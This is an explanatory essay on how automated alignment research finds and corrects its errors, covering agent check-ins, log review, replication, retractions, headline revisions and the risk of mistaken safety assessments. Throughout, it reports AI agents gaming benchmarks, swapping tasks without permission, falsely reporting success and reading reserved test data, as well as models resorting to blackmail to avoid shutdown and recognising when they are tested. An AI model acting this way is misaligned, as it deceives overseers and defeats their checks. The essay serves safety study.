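The agents did the same in a repeat with a different Claude model and no interventions, and the researcher dismissed that run as worthless. But one agent had restarted with a fresh memory and begun collecting data from an online forum for alignment research, and others had brought in outside AI models to test their claims. The researcher overlooked this useful work, and also overlooked cheating in another run that seemed to go well.

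### Asking an agent what it is doing

The Arcadia team found most of this through mid-run check-ins. A check-in works as follows:

1. The researchers copy an agent's conversation partway through the run, so that the original agent continues undisturbed.
2. They ask the copy to describe its current goal, and whether it would act differently if there were no competition.
3. A judge model compares the answers and the agent's behaviour with what the researchers wanted, and gives a score from 0 to 100.
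4. The researchers read the log around the points where the score drops.

Reading the logs takes little effort, and the researchers can also do it after a run has finished. The agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. The agent that had submitted near-duplicates wrote that it was sampling the noise because only its best score would count.

Such answers are still weak evidence. An agent may lie or say what it thinks the questioner wants to hear. The question about competition is also leading, and could prompt an agent to blame the leaderboard for behaviour that had another cause. An agent may also be sincere but wrong about its own choices, as GPT-6-Luna may have been in the immigration experiment.

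An agent's admission of a problem is more useful than an assurance that all is well, because it gives the researcher something specific to check. If an agent says it is resubmitting the same method, the researcher can look at the submissions to see whether this is true. A simple program can also detect repeated submissions by comparing each one with those before it, even if the agent admits nothing.

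### What a careful reader can still miss

The most obvious obstacle is volume. At ten minutes each, 200 submissions take 33 hours to read, about twice as long as the run. Reading a sample is quicker but can miss rare problems. If two of the 200 submissions involve cheating, a random sample of 20 has only a 19% chance of including at least one of them. Near-duplicates are even harder to catch by sampling, because each looks normal unless the reader also sees the others.

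Random samples are better at revealing common problems. *Into the Unknown* (2026) inspected a random 64 of 105 agent submissions by hand, so the researchers' expectations couldn't influence which ones they read. It found that agents often treated a limited check as proof that a whole task was complete, and replaced required experiments with easier ones without permission.

Expectations can still influence how people interpret logs. Kirgis and colleagues warn that they may have more readily noticed failures that fit their views, and say that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They released their logs for the project whose original paper is now public, so others can check their interpretation. Releasing logs is still uncommon. According to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), almost every earlier evaluation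 of this kind lacked at least one basic safeguard, such as public logs or a record of human interventions.

The problem remains when an AI reads the log, because a researcher who thinks a run went well will probably ask the AI to confirm it. The reproducibility experiment with Codex showed that a prompt like that can make an AI checker miss more errors. Researchers could reduce this risk by writing their questions before opening the log and asking the same ones about good and bad runs. A second reader who doesn't know the final score would also help.

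AI readers may also share the author's blind spots, especially if both run on the same model, as they did in Anthropic's August program. A different model is a better choice, though models trained on similar text may still make some of the same mistakes.

Researchers can measure what an AI reader misses by testing it on errors they already know about. Garikaparthi and colleagues planted cheating in runs while developing their log inspector. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, tested a transcript reader on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, and still treats its counts as lower bounds. If a reader catches 80% of the known errors and then flags 20 genuine ones in a new log, the log probably contains about 25, but only if the unknown errors are as easy to find as the known ones. Errors that nobody thought to plant may be much harder to find.

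Some of an agent's reasoning may never appear in the log, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening. Commands, data and outputs would still be available even if the written reasoning became useless. They are enough to reveal a duplicate submission or an empty data store, but they often don't show why an agent preferred one defensible analysis to another.

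Ideas that an agent never considered don't appear in its log either. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 runs on one task, teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. The agents gave their methods different names, but every method combined the same two standard techniques. Any one of these logs, read alone, would have seemed to show a reasonable search. The researchers saw what was missing only when they compared many runs, and partly because they already knew that a different solution existed.

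## How errors leave the record: replication, retraction and revised headlines

An error that nobody notices in the log can still be found later, when someone repeats the experiment or spots a flaw in the published argument. Many scientists accept frequent errors in individual papers because they expect their field to correct them eventually. Whether that is good enough for alignment research depends on how often and how quickly such corrections happen.

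### Peirce's long run

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave this expectation its classic form. In 1878 he described the truth as the opinion on which everyone who investigates is fated to agree. Twenty years later he claimed that any inquiry, if people carry it far enough, has "the vital power of self-correction and of growth".

Peirce's best example of self-correction was sampling. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of its conversations and a researcher wants to estimate that rate. The typical chance error is 1.7 percentage points with 100 randomly chosen conversations and 0.17 with 10,000. More sampling brings the estimate closer to 3%, even if the first sample was far off. Peirce required the sample to be random. He also required the researcher to name the property of interest before looking, a rule he called predesignation, which resembles modern preregistration.

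Larry Laudan objected, in *Peirce and the Trivialization of the Self-Correcting Thesis* (1973), that Peirce had made his case only for sampling and then written as if it covered science in general. Laudan distinguished a method's ability to expose a false theory from its ability to supply a better one. Sampling does both, because the new average automatically replaces the old one. But if an experiment refutes a theory of why models deceive people, the researcher still has to think of a better theory, and nothing guarantees that anyone will.

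Even sampling corrects only some errors. If an AI judge grades the conversations and overlooks half of the misbehaviour, the estimate will settle at 1.5%, and 10,000 conversations will only make the researcher more confident in the wrong number. In *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis* (2005), Deborah Mayo defended Peirce on this point, reading him as saying that good inquiry also tests its own assumptions. The researcher could, for example, plant known cases of misbehaviour and count how many the judge finds. Mayo's reading makes Peirce's thesis much more plausible, but self-correction then depends on somebody running the extra check.

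The thesis also sets no deadline for reaching the right answer. Suppose a rule for estimating the share of bad conversations reports 0% for the first million conversations, then switches to the sample average. It converges on 3% just as surely as a rule that uses the sample average from the start, but it is useless until it switches. A proof that a method eventually converges therefore puts no limit on how wrong it can be at any given time.

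The chance of finding an error by a particular date depends on the rate at which errors are found. Suppose an undetected error has a 5% chance of being found each month. The chance of finding it within ten years is 99.8%, which seems to support Peirce, but the chance is only 46% within one year and 14% within three months. A developer who has to decide about deployment in three months should care about the three-month figure, particularly since, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, automated research could produce a badly misleading safety case even if no agent is trying to sabotage it.

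### How often claims survive a repeat

The best-known measurement of replication, *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), repeated 100 studies that three leading psychology journals had published in 2008. A significant result was reported in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from about 0.40 to 0.20. Results with stronger original evidence replicated more often. About 63% of those with an original p-value below 0.001 replicated, compared with 18% of those just under the 5% threshold.

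The 36% doesn't measure how many of the original claims were true, because a replication can miss a real effect by chance or because it differs from the original in some way that matters. Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016) argued in a published comment that some of the replications had departed a good deal from the original procedures. This is a fair objection to any single failure, but the halving of the average effect is harder to explain by bad luck, because luck in the replications would have raised some effects as well as lowering others.

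Later projects in other fields found broadly similar results. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative repeated laboratory experiments that used three common methods (*Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, 2025). Between 15% and 45% of the experiments replicated, depending on the criterion, and the original effects were on average about 60% larger than those in the replications. Tyner and colleagues found a significant effect in the original direction for about half of 164 papers (*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, 2026).

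It took seven years and a large organised project to find out which of the 2008 psychology results held up. Ioannidis explained why the wait can be so long in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* (2012), which sorts claims by whether they are true and by what happens when someone repeats the study:

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| The replication gets it right | Optimal | Self-correcting |
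| The replication gets it wrong | False nonreplication | Perpetuated fallacy |
| Nobody attempts a replication | Unconfirmed discovery | Unchallenged fallacy |

A false claim can have three outcomes, and only one removes it from the record. Ioannidis suspected that in several fields, including much of psychology, false claims with the other two outcomes might make up most of the published evidence. This was a judgement, not a count, but the little credit that replications earn could explain it.

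Research agents should make the bottom row less common, because they can rerun experiments easily and have no career to protect. The middle row is more worrying, because a replication that reuses the original's code, benchmark or judge will usually reproduce its mistakes. In the August 2026 program, Chen and colleagues applied each chosen method to a second model, 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the first, and the improvement on the held-out benchmark persisted. The methods therefore probably didn't work only because of a quirk in one small model. But if that benchmark had been measuring the wrong thing, both tests would have supported the same wrong conclusion.

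### A retracted study of replicability

*High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) was an attempt to show that better methods solve the problem, but it became an example of it. The paper described four laboratories that discovered 16 new effects and then repeated one another's studies, using large samples and preregistered tests. It reported that 86% of the replications succeeded and attributed this to those practices.

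Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer then compared the paper with the project's own records. They objected that the researchers had originally set out to study something else and had not preregistered the analysis behind the headline, although the paper said they had. The editors of *Nature Human Behaviour* upheld these concerns and added that the team had chosen outcomes and analyses with knowledge of the data. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, about ten months after publishing it. The researchers agreed to the retraction because of the incorrect statements about preregistration, but disputed the other concerns.

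The 86% figure may still be right, but readers can't treat it as the result of a planned test. The team included some of the best-known critics of flexible analysis, among them Brian Nosek and Leif Nelson, so knowing about the problem did not protect them from it. Two people found the error by reading a dated public record, and the correction still took most of a year.

### After a claim has failed

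Citations give a rough idea of whether people stop relying on a claim once it has failed.

In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) looked at papers from three large replication projects in psychology, economics and general science journals. Papers that failed to replicate were cited more than those that replicated, and the gap did not shrink after the failures became public. Only 12% of the later citations of failed papers mentioned the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards to results they find interesting.

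In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (2022), Paul von Hippel tracked citations to 98 of the psychology papers from the 2015 project. Compared with a successful replication, a failed one reduced later citations by 5% to 9%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited the replication. One likely reason is that all the replication results appeared in a single paper, which someone looking up a 2008 study might not have come across. Citations are also an imperfect measure of belief, since people cite papers for their methods or to criticise them. Still, a larger drop would be expected if the failures had changed many minds.

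Retraction is a much stronger signal than a failed replication, and it can be fairly quick. Science Chronicle (2025) reports that the median time to retraction for papers on COVID-19 was 29 days for preprints and 139 days for journal articles. It notes that anyone can comment under a preprint as soon as it appears. These medians cover only retracted papers, so they leave out the slowest cases, in which the error still hasn't been corrected.

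Researchers can also cite a paper widely before its retraction. In May 2025 a Springer Nature journal published a study concluding that ChatGPT has a large positive effect on students' performance. According to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*, other researchers had cited the study hundreds of times before it was retracted.

Language models could repeat claims from retracted papers. Medical researchers asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Its answers drew on retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. GPT-4o is now old, and an agent that searches the web is more likely to find a retraction notice.

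In the August program, Chen and colleagues had four "librarian" agents survey the literature before each run, and the research agents could read and extend the survey throughout. Each entry describes a method, the idea behind it, when it should help and how to reproduce it. The listed contents don't include whether anyone has replicated the result or withdrawn the paper, so a research agent may have to look for that itself. The agents seem to have depended on the survey, because they closed 29% of the safety gap on sycophancy with it and 21% without it, though this compares only one run of each kind.

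A bad paper about a training method does limited damage, since an agent that relies on it will test the method and see a poor score. A false claim about why a failure arises, or that another approach doesn't work, is more likely to survive, because the agent may never test it.

### Three manuscripts in a day

Correction can also be fast. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an internal AI model, covering 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI listed the withdrawals in a public history file alongside the manuscripts.

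Several features of mathematics help to explain the speed. The evidence for a theorem is its proof, and the whole proof was available to read, so nobody needed to collect data, rent processors or ask for the original logs. A wrong sign is in a particular line, and once someone points it out, there is little room to dispute the error, though it may be less clear whether the argument can be repaired. The release also attracted a lot of attention, which gave many qualified people a reason to check the proof.

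OpenAI withdrew the manuscript containing the faulty argument and the two others that built on it together. It could identify those two because mathematicians write down which earlier results they use. In psychology, by contrast, most later citations of a study that failed to replicate didn't mention the failure.

Three withdrawals in 722 is about 0.4%. This counts only the errors that people found and OpenAI acted on in one day, and a subtler mistake would have taken longer, so it isn't an estimate of the error rate.

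Some errors in alignment research can be found by reading the code, as with the bug in Claude's autoencoder sprint. But a claim that a training method makes a model more honest can be false even when every line of the code is correct, because the winning score was lucky or the benchmark measures something other than honesty. A critic has to run new experiments to show this, and if they give a lower score, the original team can reasonably reply that the new setup was different.

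### What a history of revisions can reveal

An outsider who can't check a program's experiments can still look at how its headlines have changed. There is a simple test for this, which relies on calibration. An estimate is calibrated if, on average, it matches the truth given the evidence available at the time. Suppose a team reports that its method closes 80% of a safety gap, but would privately expect a retest to bring the figure down to 70%. The team should then have reported 70% in the first place. Any change that someone could predict belongs in today's estimate already, so for calibrated estimates

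average next estimate, given today's evidence = today's estimate

If a headline figure is unbiased, its expected revision is zero. Suppose successive retests of the same method lower the figure from 80% to 71%, then 65%, then 60%. After the first two drops, most people would have expected a third. If this happens to one claim after another, the early figures were inflated, most likely because the team picked each method for a high score that was partly due to luck.

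Rises and falls can differ in frequency even when the expected revision is zero. Suppose a team gives a model a 90% chance of being safe and is about to run one more test. A safe model always passes, and an unsafe model fails half the time.

| Result | Chance of this result | New estimate that the model is safe | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 95% | 94.7% | +4.7 points |
| Fail | 5% | 0% | −90 points |

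The average revision is 0.95 × 4.7 − 0.05 × 90, which is zero apart from rounding, yet rises outnumber falls by nineteen to one. If the team runs five independent tests of this kind, it has about a 77% chance of seeing only rises, even though its estimates are perfectly calibrated.

The same example shows that an estimate can keep shrinking even when nobody has inflated it. The estimated probability that the model is unsafe starts at 10%, then drops to 5.3% after one pass and 2.7% after two. It shrinks steadily in nine histories out of ten because these small, frequent falls balance a rare, very large rise. A single claim that keeps shrinking therefore proves little by itself. The test needs many claims, and it needs the size of each revision as well as its direction.

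The average change on retesting becomes quite informative with enough claims. Suppose a program retests 20 of its headline claims and the estimates fall by an average of 10 points, with a standard deviation of 15. The standard error is 15/√20, or about 3.4 points, so the fall is roughly three times what chance alone would typically produce. In the 100 psychology studies, the fall was clearly larger than chance would explain. The average effect fell by half, so a reader in 2008 who halved every published effect would have been closer to the truth than one who accepted them as published.

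Anyone who applies the test to a research program has to watch for a few things:

- **The claim has to stay the same.** A history of best scores so far, like the one from Chanin's autoencoder run, can only go up, whether or not the scores are inflated.
- **Someone has to choose the retests fairly.** If a team rechecks only the results it finds suspiciously good, the average revision will be negative even if its estimates as a whole are fine. Retesting a random sample avoids this.
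- **Passing is weak evidence.** A program that never rechecks anything has an average revision of exactly zero. So does one whose retests all use the judge that overlooks half of the misbehaviour.

### The changed title of the August report

Anthropic published a report by Chen and colleagues on 28 August 2026 under the title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. By 2 September the title had become *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, and a copy of the blog version stored in November also has the new title. The change removed "reliably" and added "well-characterized", which limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure.

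| | Original paper | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures" | "Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures" |
| General capability, in the abstract | "preserving" | "largely preserving" |
| What the human researchers developed, in the abstract | "methods" | "one-shot methods" |
| Scope of the abstract's last sentence | "well-characterized failures" | The same |
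| Methods flagged for cheating | 39 of 1,601 | The same |
| Safety gap closed on the early Opus 4.8 checkpoint | 65%, against 72% for the released model | The same |

The evidence doesn't show that criticism led Chen and colleagues to scale back an inflated claim. Neither version of the paper gives a reason for the new title. The main figures are the same in both, so there is no numerical revision to include in an average, and one change of title would be far too little data for one anyway. The original abstract had already limited its conclusion to well-characterized failures, so the new title made the headline consistent with the abstract. The wording also didn't all change at once, since Chen and colleagues had already written "largely preserving" in the summary of a blog copy that still had the old title.

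All three wording changes in the table make the claim more modest, and the new wording fits the results better. Besides the drop in instruction-following described earlier, the method for reward hacking lost 10 points on a test of school mathematics, so "largely preserving" is more accurate than "preserving". "One-shot" makes clear that the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas.

The appendix also contains a change that someone who followed only the headline would miss. In the original, the benchmarks for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) include attacks that give the model a persona to play. The later version instead lists attacks that add an optimised string of text to the request. This affects what the jailbreak score measures, but again neither version explains the difference. The later version may correct the description or reflect a changed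 test, and a dated note like the one OpenAI kept for its manuscripts would have shown which.

The softer wording also hadn't reached Anthropic's own summary page in a copy archived in November, which still says that Claude found fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities". Further down, the page warns that the methods may have harmed abilities that weren't tested, but it doesn't mention the drop in instruction-following that the researchers measured.

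## Why later evidence may not correct a safety claim in time

A mistaken safety assessment can be much harder to correct in time than the title of Anthropic's August report, which the company changed in only a few days. Bowkis and colleagues at UK AISI argue that automated alignment research could easily produce mistaken safety assessments, even if no agent sabotages the research.

### The argument

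The program they describe has to deliver an overall safety assessment that is calibrated and also shows low risk. By risk they mean the probability that the next model is scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They set aside two other ways to fail: the current agents might already be scheming, or the program might find no way to align the next model. If it found none, the developer would at least know. Bowkis and colleagues worry about a program that fails while its results look convincing, and their argument has four premises:

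1. People can measure alignment only through proxies.
2. Deciding what the proxies show takes judgement, and people's judgement on such questions is systematically flawed.
3. Errors in agents' research are harder to spot than errors in people's research.
4. A mistaken assessment can lead to deployment before later evidence exposes it.

Researchers have to use proxies because they can't put a model in charge of something dangerous to see what it does. Instead, they give it honesty tests, examine its activations, or study "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to decide what each result implies about the real model in real use.

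Bowkis and colleagues call a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear criteria for success. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Few people could define exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but nearly everyone recognises one. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when judges tend to make the same mistake. Asking more judges won't remove a shared mistake, and an agent that learns from their ratings will probably learn it too.

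They give several reasons why agents' errors should be harder to spot. Training rewards work that people approve of, so the errors that remain are mostly ones people don't notice. Agents also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. An agent might save a test in a file called "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see the name. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Agents also produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry, and future agents may use arguments that no person can follow.

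These reasons are plausible, but there is little direct evidence that agents' errors are harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These results show that agents often misbehave on hard tasks, but people caught these cases. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. In some ways agents are easier to check than people, because they leave a full log and a developer can rerun them hundreds of times.

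The premise about deployment draws on *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a colleague (Griffin, 2026) that describes a trade-off between safe feedback and direct feedback. For example, testing a drug on cells in a dish is safe, but the cells may not respond as patients would, while testing it on patients is direct but may kill them. Someone training an AI to make money can move gradually from safe to direct feedback by letting it trade with pretend money, then with real money, and finally letting it run a company. If the company fails, the developer can usually try again. For alignment, the most direct test is to deploy a very capable model and see whether it causes a catastrophe, but if it does, people may be unable to learn from the result.

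### Ten tests that share an assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound, because whoever combines the results can make a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, for example that an AI assistant is best understood as a character the model has learned to play. Treating the papers as independent would make the model look much safer than the evidence justifies. Bowkis and colleagues give no figures, but a simple calculation shows how large this error can be.

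Suppose a safe model passes each of ten tests with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3. Each pass favours safety by 3 to 1. If the tests are independent, ten passes favour safety by 3^10 to 1, or 59,049 to 1.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption behind all ten tests is false, and that unsafe models then pass just as often as safe ones. This could happen if they recognised the tests and behaved well in them. The probability of ten passes is

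safe model: 0.9^10 ≈ 0.349

unsafe model: 0.9 × 0.3^10 + 0.1 × 0.9^10 ≈ 0.0349

The ratio is now about 10 to 1. A developer who started with a 20% chance that the model was unsafe would put the remaining risk at 1 in 236,000 on the first calculation and 1 in 41 on the second.

Running more tests of the same kind hardly helps. Three passes already give a ratio of 7.5 to 1, and a million passes could not push it above 10 to 1. The ceiling is one divided by the probability that the assumption is false. Tests that rely on different assumptions are worth far more, as the table shows for ten passes when each assumption has its own independent 10% chance of being false:

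| Arrangement of the ten tests | Ratio in favour of safety |
|---|---|
| All ten share one assumption | 10 to 1 |
| Two groups of five, one assumption per group | 93 to 1 |
| Five groups of two | 3,125 to 1 |
| A separate assumption for each test | 9,537 to 1 |
| No doubtful assumptions | 59,049 to 1 |

Researchers can also test the assumption by giving the ten tests to a model they know is unsafe. It should pass about three if the assumption is true and about nine if it is false. If it passes three, the probability that the assumption is false falls from 10% to about four in a million, and the new model's ten passes favour safety by about 49,000 to 1. This works only if the two models are alike in the ways that affect whether the tests catch them. If there is still a 5% chance that the tests catch the known unsafe model but would miss the new one, the ratio falls to about 20 to 1.

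The assumptions that a set of studies shares aren't always obvious. It is easy to see that two papers use the same interpretability technique, but harder to spot a bias that every agent picked up from the same training data. The links between studies can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every study that had ruled this out would fail at the same time. In the online discussion of the paper, one reader compared this to the pricing of mortgage securities before 2008, when analysts estimated correlations from years in which house prices had only risen.

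Bowkis and colleagues consider basing the assessment on a few key papers, which would make the evidence easier to combine. But if an agent picks the papers, the assessment depends on that agent's judgement. They also suggest borrowing Bayesian belief networks from safety engineering. These are diagrams that record which claims depend on which others, with a probability for each link. A network would force people to state the assumptions they know about, but would leave out any nobody had thought of.

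### Discounting work by agents

Another reader objected that people won't take agents' results at face value. They will know that some of the work is bad but not which parts, so they will change their minds less than the volume of research seems to justify. Millions of papers by agents might then change their minds only as much as thousands by people would. On this view, unreliable research mainly wastes effort, and overconfidence is a smaller problem.

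Sensible people do discount results from a source they don't fully trust, but when the results share an assumption, the discount has to apply to the whole group rather than to each result separately. Suppose a cautious developer treats each pass in the example as only twice as likely to come from a safe model as from an unsafe one, instead of three times. Ten passes still favour safety by 1,024 to 1, which is about a hundred times too much, and the error grows with every further test.

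A developer who discounted the group correctly would stop at 10 to 1 and find that further work by the agents added almost nothing, so that effort would be wasted, as the reader predicted. The danger Bowkis and colleagues describe arises if the developer then deploys the model anyway, or loses patience and starts counting the tests as independent.

### How much of the work can people check?

Chen and colleagues address the argument in their August report, replying that in their program "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works." The reply is convincing for a claim such as "this method improves the score on a deception benchmark", because anyone with the model and the benchmark can repeat the measurement. The gains on benchmarks hidden from the agents also make luck an unlikely explanation.

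People still had to decide which benchmarks to trust. Before accepting one, the researchers read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses. If 5% of a benchmark's questions were flawed, a random sample of 25 would have a 28% chance of including none of the flawed ones. Some benchmarks used a language model to grade the answers. In the Petri audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented and judged the conversations, so a blind spot in that model could affect the audits for all ten alignment failures.

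Chen and colleagues don't claim their reply covers open-ended research. They also point out that some failures have no benchmark, either because the failures are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one.

The reply applies to alignment research only to the extent that the research resembles their program. Carlsmith's three categories are useful for judging this because they sort research by how people can evaluate it when they need the answer. He doesn't count relativity as conceptual research, even though it was a great conceptual advance, because physicists could check it with mathematics and observation. The question of how a future model will behave also has a true answer, but a developer can't look it up when deciding whether to deploy that model.

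Carlsmith classes most experiments on AI models as normal science, where people have a good record of telling sound work from unsound. He thinks alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists and physicists, since they can look inside the systems they study and run experiments at computer speed.

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, sorts the work by its purpose. Empirical research uses experiments to learn about alignment, while direct alignment work makes a particular model more aligned, much as engineering applies science. Conceptual research works out what to aim for and how to measure it. The people who run an experiment often design its metric as well, but Cotton-Barratt counts metric design as conceptual, and says it is often the hardest part. A project on honesty might divide up like this:

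| Task | Carlsmith's category | Cotton-Barratt's category | How people can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a model's score on an honesty benchmark | Number-go-up | Direct | Run the benchmark again |
| Find out why the score rose | Normal science | Empirical | Test the explanation's predictions |
| Decide whether the benchmark measures honesty | Partly conceptual | Conceptual | Some experiments, but largely argument |
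| Judge from all the evidence whether the model is safe | Partly conceptual | Closest to conceptual | Largely argument |

Automation is furthest along at the top of this table, but a decision to deploy depends on the bottom row. Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that building a safety case is at least partly a conceptual task. They differ mainly in how much of a problem they think this is. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts without first making major conceptual advances. That AI could then run experiments on how to judge harder work. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether people who miss them can find them with an AI's help.

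Bowkis and colleagues also want such experiments, but they doubt that existing methods will be enough. One approach is debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides so that a person has to judge only the point that decides the dispute. In a safety assessment, some of those points would still be hard to judge. Someone would also have to combine many uncertain answers whose errors are related, which is the same difficulty as in the ten-test example.

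Part of the task may be easier than they suggest. A reader who works on verifying physical AI systems pointed out that engineers can measure whether their tests covered the relevant situations and whether the system behaved acceptably in each. Engineers also have established ways to find situations that nobody had listed. The reader accepted that good coverage doesn't show whether a test measures the right property, and doesn't solve the problem of combining related evidence.

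### Will the results hold for stronger models?

The best reason for optimism is that current models tend to fail in ways people can see and fix. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) reports that in early 2025, models from several developers were cheating on coding tests and lying, and most would readily blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo. But in Anthropic's automated audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, was much better aligned than the models released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. Some additional training data cut the rate of behaviour like blackmail to almost zero.

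Most safety tests assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Anthropic also checked this assumption and saw early signs that models could tell when they were being tested. For Opus 4.5, researchers traced much of this awareness to one set of training data and removed that data. The final model was less aware of being tested and less misaligned, although the measure of misalignment was an automated audit, which Leike calls very imperfect. Still, the result shows that researchers can find and fix at least some problems that would affect many tests at once.

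Leike doesn't assume this will keep working. He writes that alignment is still "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what the models produce. Once they can't, he expects the work to feel more like optimising for a test that researchers can't inspect and don't fully trust. His team spent much of 2025 trying to improve supervision of hard, fuzzy tasks and made little progress.

He thinks developers may not have to solve that problem themselves. They need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. People could still read its work, and if each new model is only slightly ahead of the last, developers can improve their safeguards step by step.

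Small steps make it more likely that evidence about one model applies to the next, and the program that Bowkis and colleagues describe also relies on this. But small risks add up. If each new model had a 2% chance of making an old assumption false without anyone noticing, the chance of this happening at least once in ten models would be 18%.

A reader commenting on Leike's post argues that human science corrects its errors partly because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, and that a field relying on one family of models would lose much of that independence. The reader adds that even ordinary coding involves many small judgements, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention. Checking only the obviously fuzzy tasks would therefore miss many sources of error.

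Griffin lists two questions that may decide the dispute: how much researchers can learn about superhuman models from work on current ones, and how gradually models will change. Researchers can get some evidence on the first question with a method Carlsmith suggests. They would train a model on easy problems, see how it handles harder ones that people can still check, and use the result to predict its behaviour on problems people can't check. Carlsmith notes that the method fails if the model deliberately manipulates the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues exclude that case, so the method has a better chance of working in the cases they consider than it would with a scheming model.

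### Can correction keep pace?

A research program may find its errors too late if new models arrive quickly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have its AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI.

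The forecast relies heavily on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about test difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI. It concluded that growth in training compute couldn't explain the acceleration, but the public report omits the specific evidence.

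The forecast could easily change again. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations were nearly unchanged, and even the forecaster who expected the fastest progress gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measured progress so far had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. They also warn that the November update may contain modelling errors, though they doubt that any would change its main conclusions.

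Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an undetected error has a 5% chance of being found each month. If a new model arrives every six months, the chance of finding the error before the next model arrives is 26%. If models arrive 1.9 times as often and the search for errors doesn't speed up, the chance falls to 15%. If the search speeds up by the same factor, the chance stays at 26%. The pace of AI progress therefore matters less than whether error correction speeds up with it.

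We can't settle that from METR's estimate, because most of the tests behind it have clear goals and checkable answers. Alignment research on tasks like these will probably speed up too. Cotton-Barratt expects empirical alignment research to become automated at about the same time as AI capabilities research, since both need similar skills. Conceptual research is harder to automate because it has no verifiable sign of progress. If it lags, developers will have many experimental results before they have much help interpreting them.

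Chen and colleagues expect delays even in some experimental work. Their agents could try so many methods only because training was short and the benchmarks were fixed. More serious failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days, and researchers may need many such runs to measure them reliably. They worry that this will make alignment improve more slowly than capability.

A developer can also leave more time between finishing an assessment and deploying the model. In the example with faster releases, waiting three extra months would raise the chance of finding the error from 15% to 27%, but only if the developer uses the delay for work that could reveal the error. If the developer only repeats tests that share a false assumption, an unsafe model will keep passing them.

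## Standards for a program that corrects its errors

Extra time before a release helps only if a program spends it on checks that could overturn its claims. Researchers already know how to do most of these checks. It is harder to make sure that a program with many agents does them, so every rule needs a person or software to enforce it.

### Instructions and working controls

*The Safeguards Have to Run* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an autonomous research program, built on language models, that was assigned to develop a tool for identifying which song the band Goose was playing at a live show. Meiklejohn told the program to keep training and test data separate, and its report showed a clean split. But the program had split pairs of recordings rather than individual recordings, so the same performance could appear in one pair during training and in another during testing. A classifier could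 therefore score well by recognising a performance from the training data. The score fell once the split was corrected.

The second attempt had stricter written rules. Each song belonged permanently to one of three groups: for trying methods, for choosing among them, or for one final test. The program opened 22 of the 25 recordings in the final group while it was still choosing its method. A label in a data file marked the recordings as reserved, but nothing stopped the program from reading them. The rules also banned a shortcut from the first attempt, treating the first and last ninety seconds of every track as composed music and the rest as improvisation, but the program's first code used it again.

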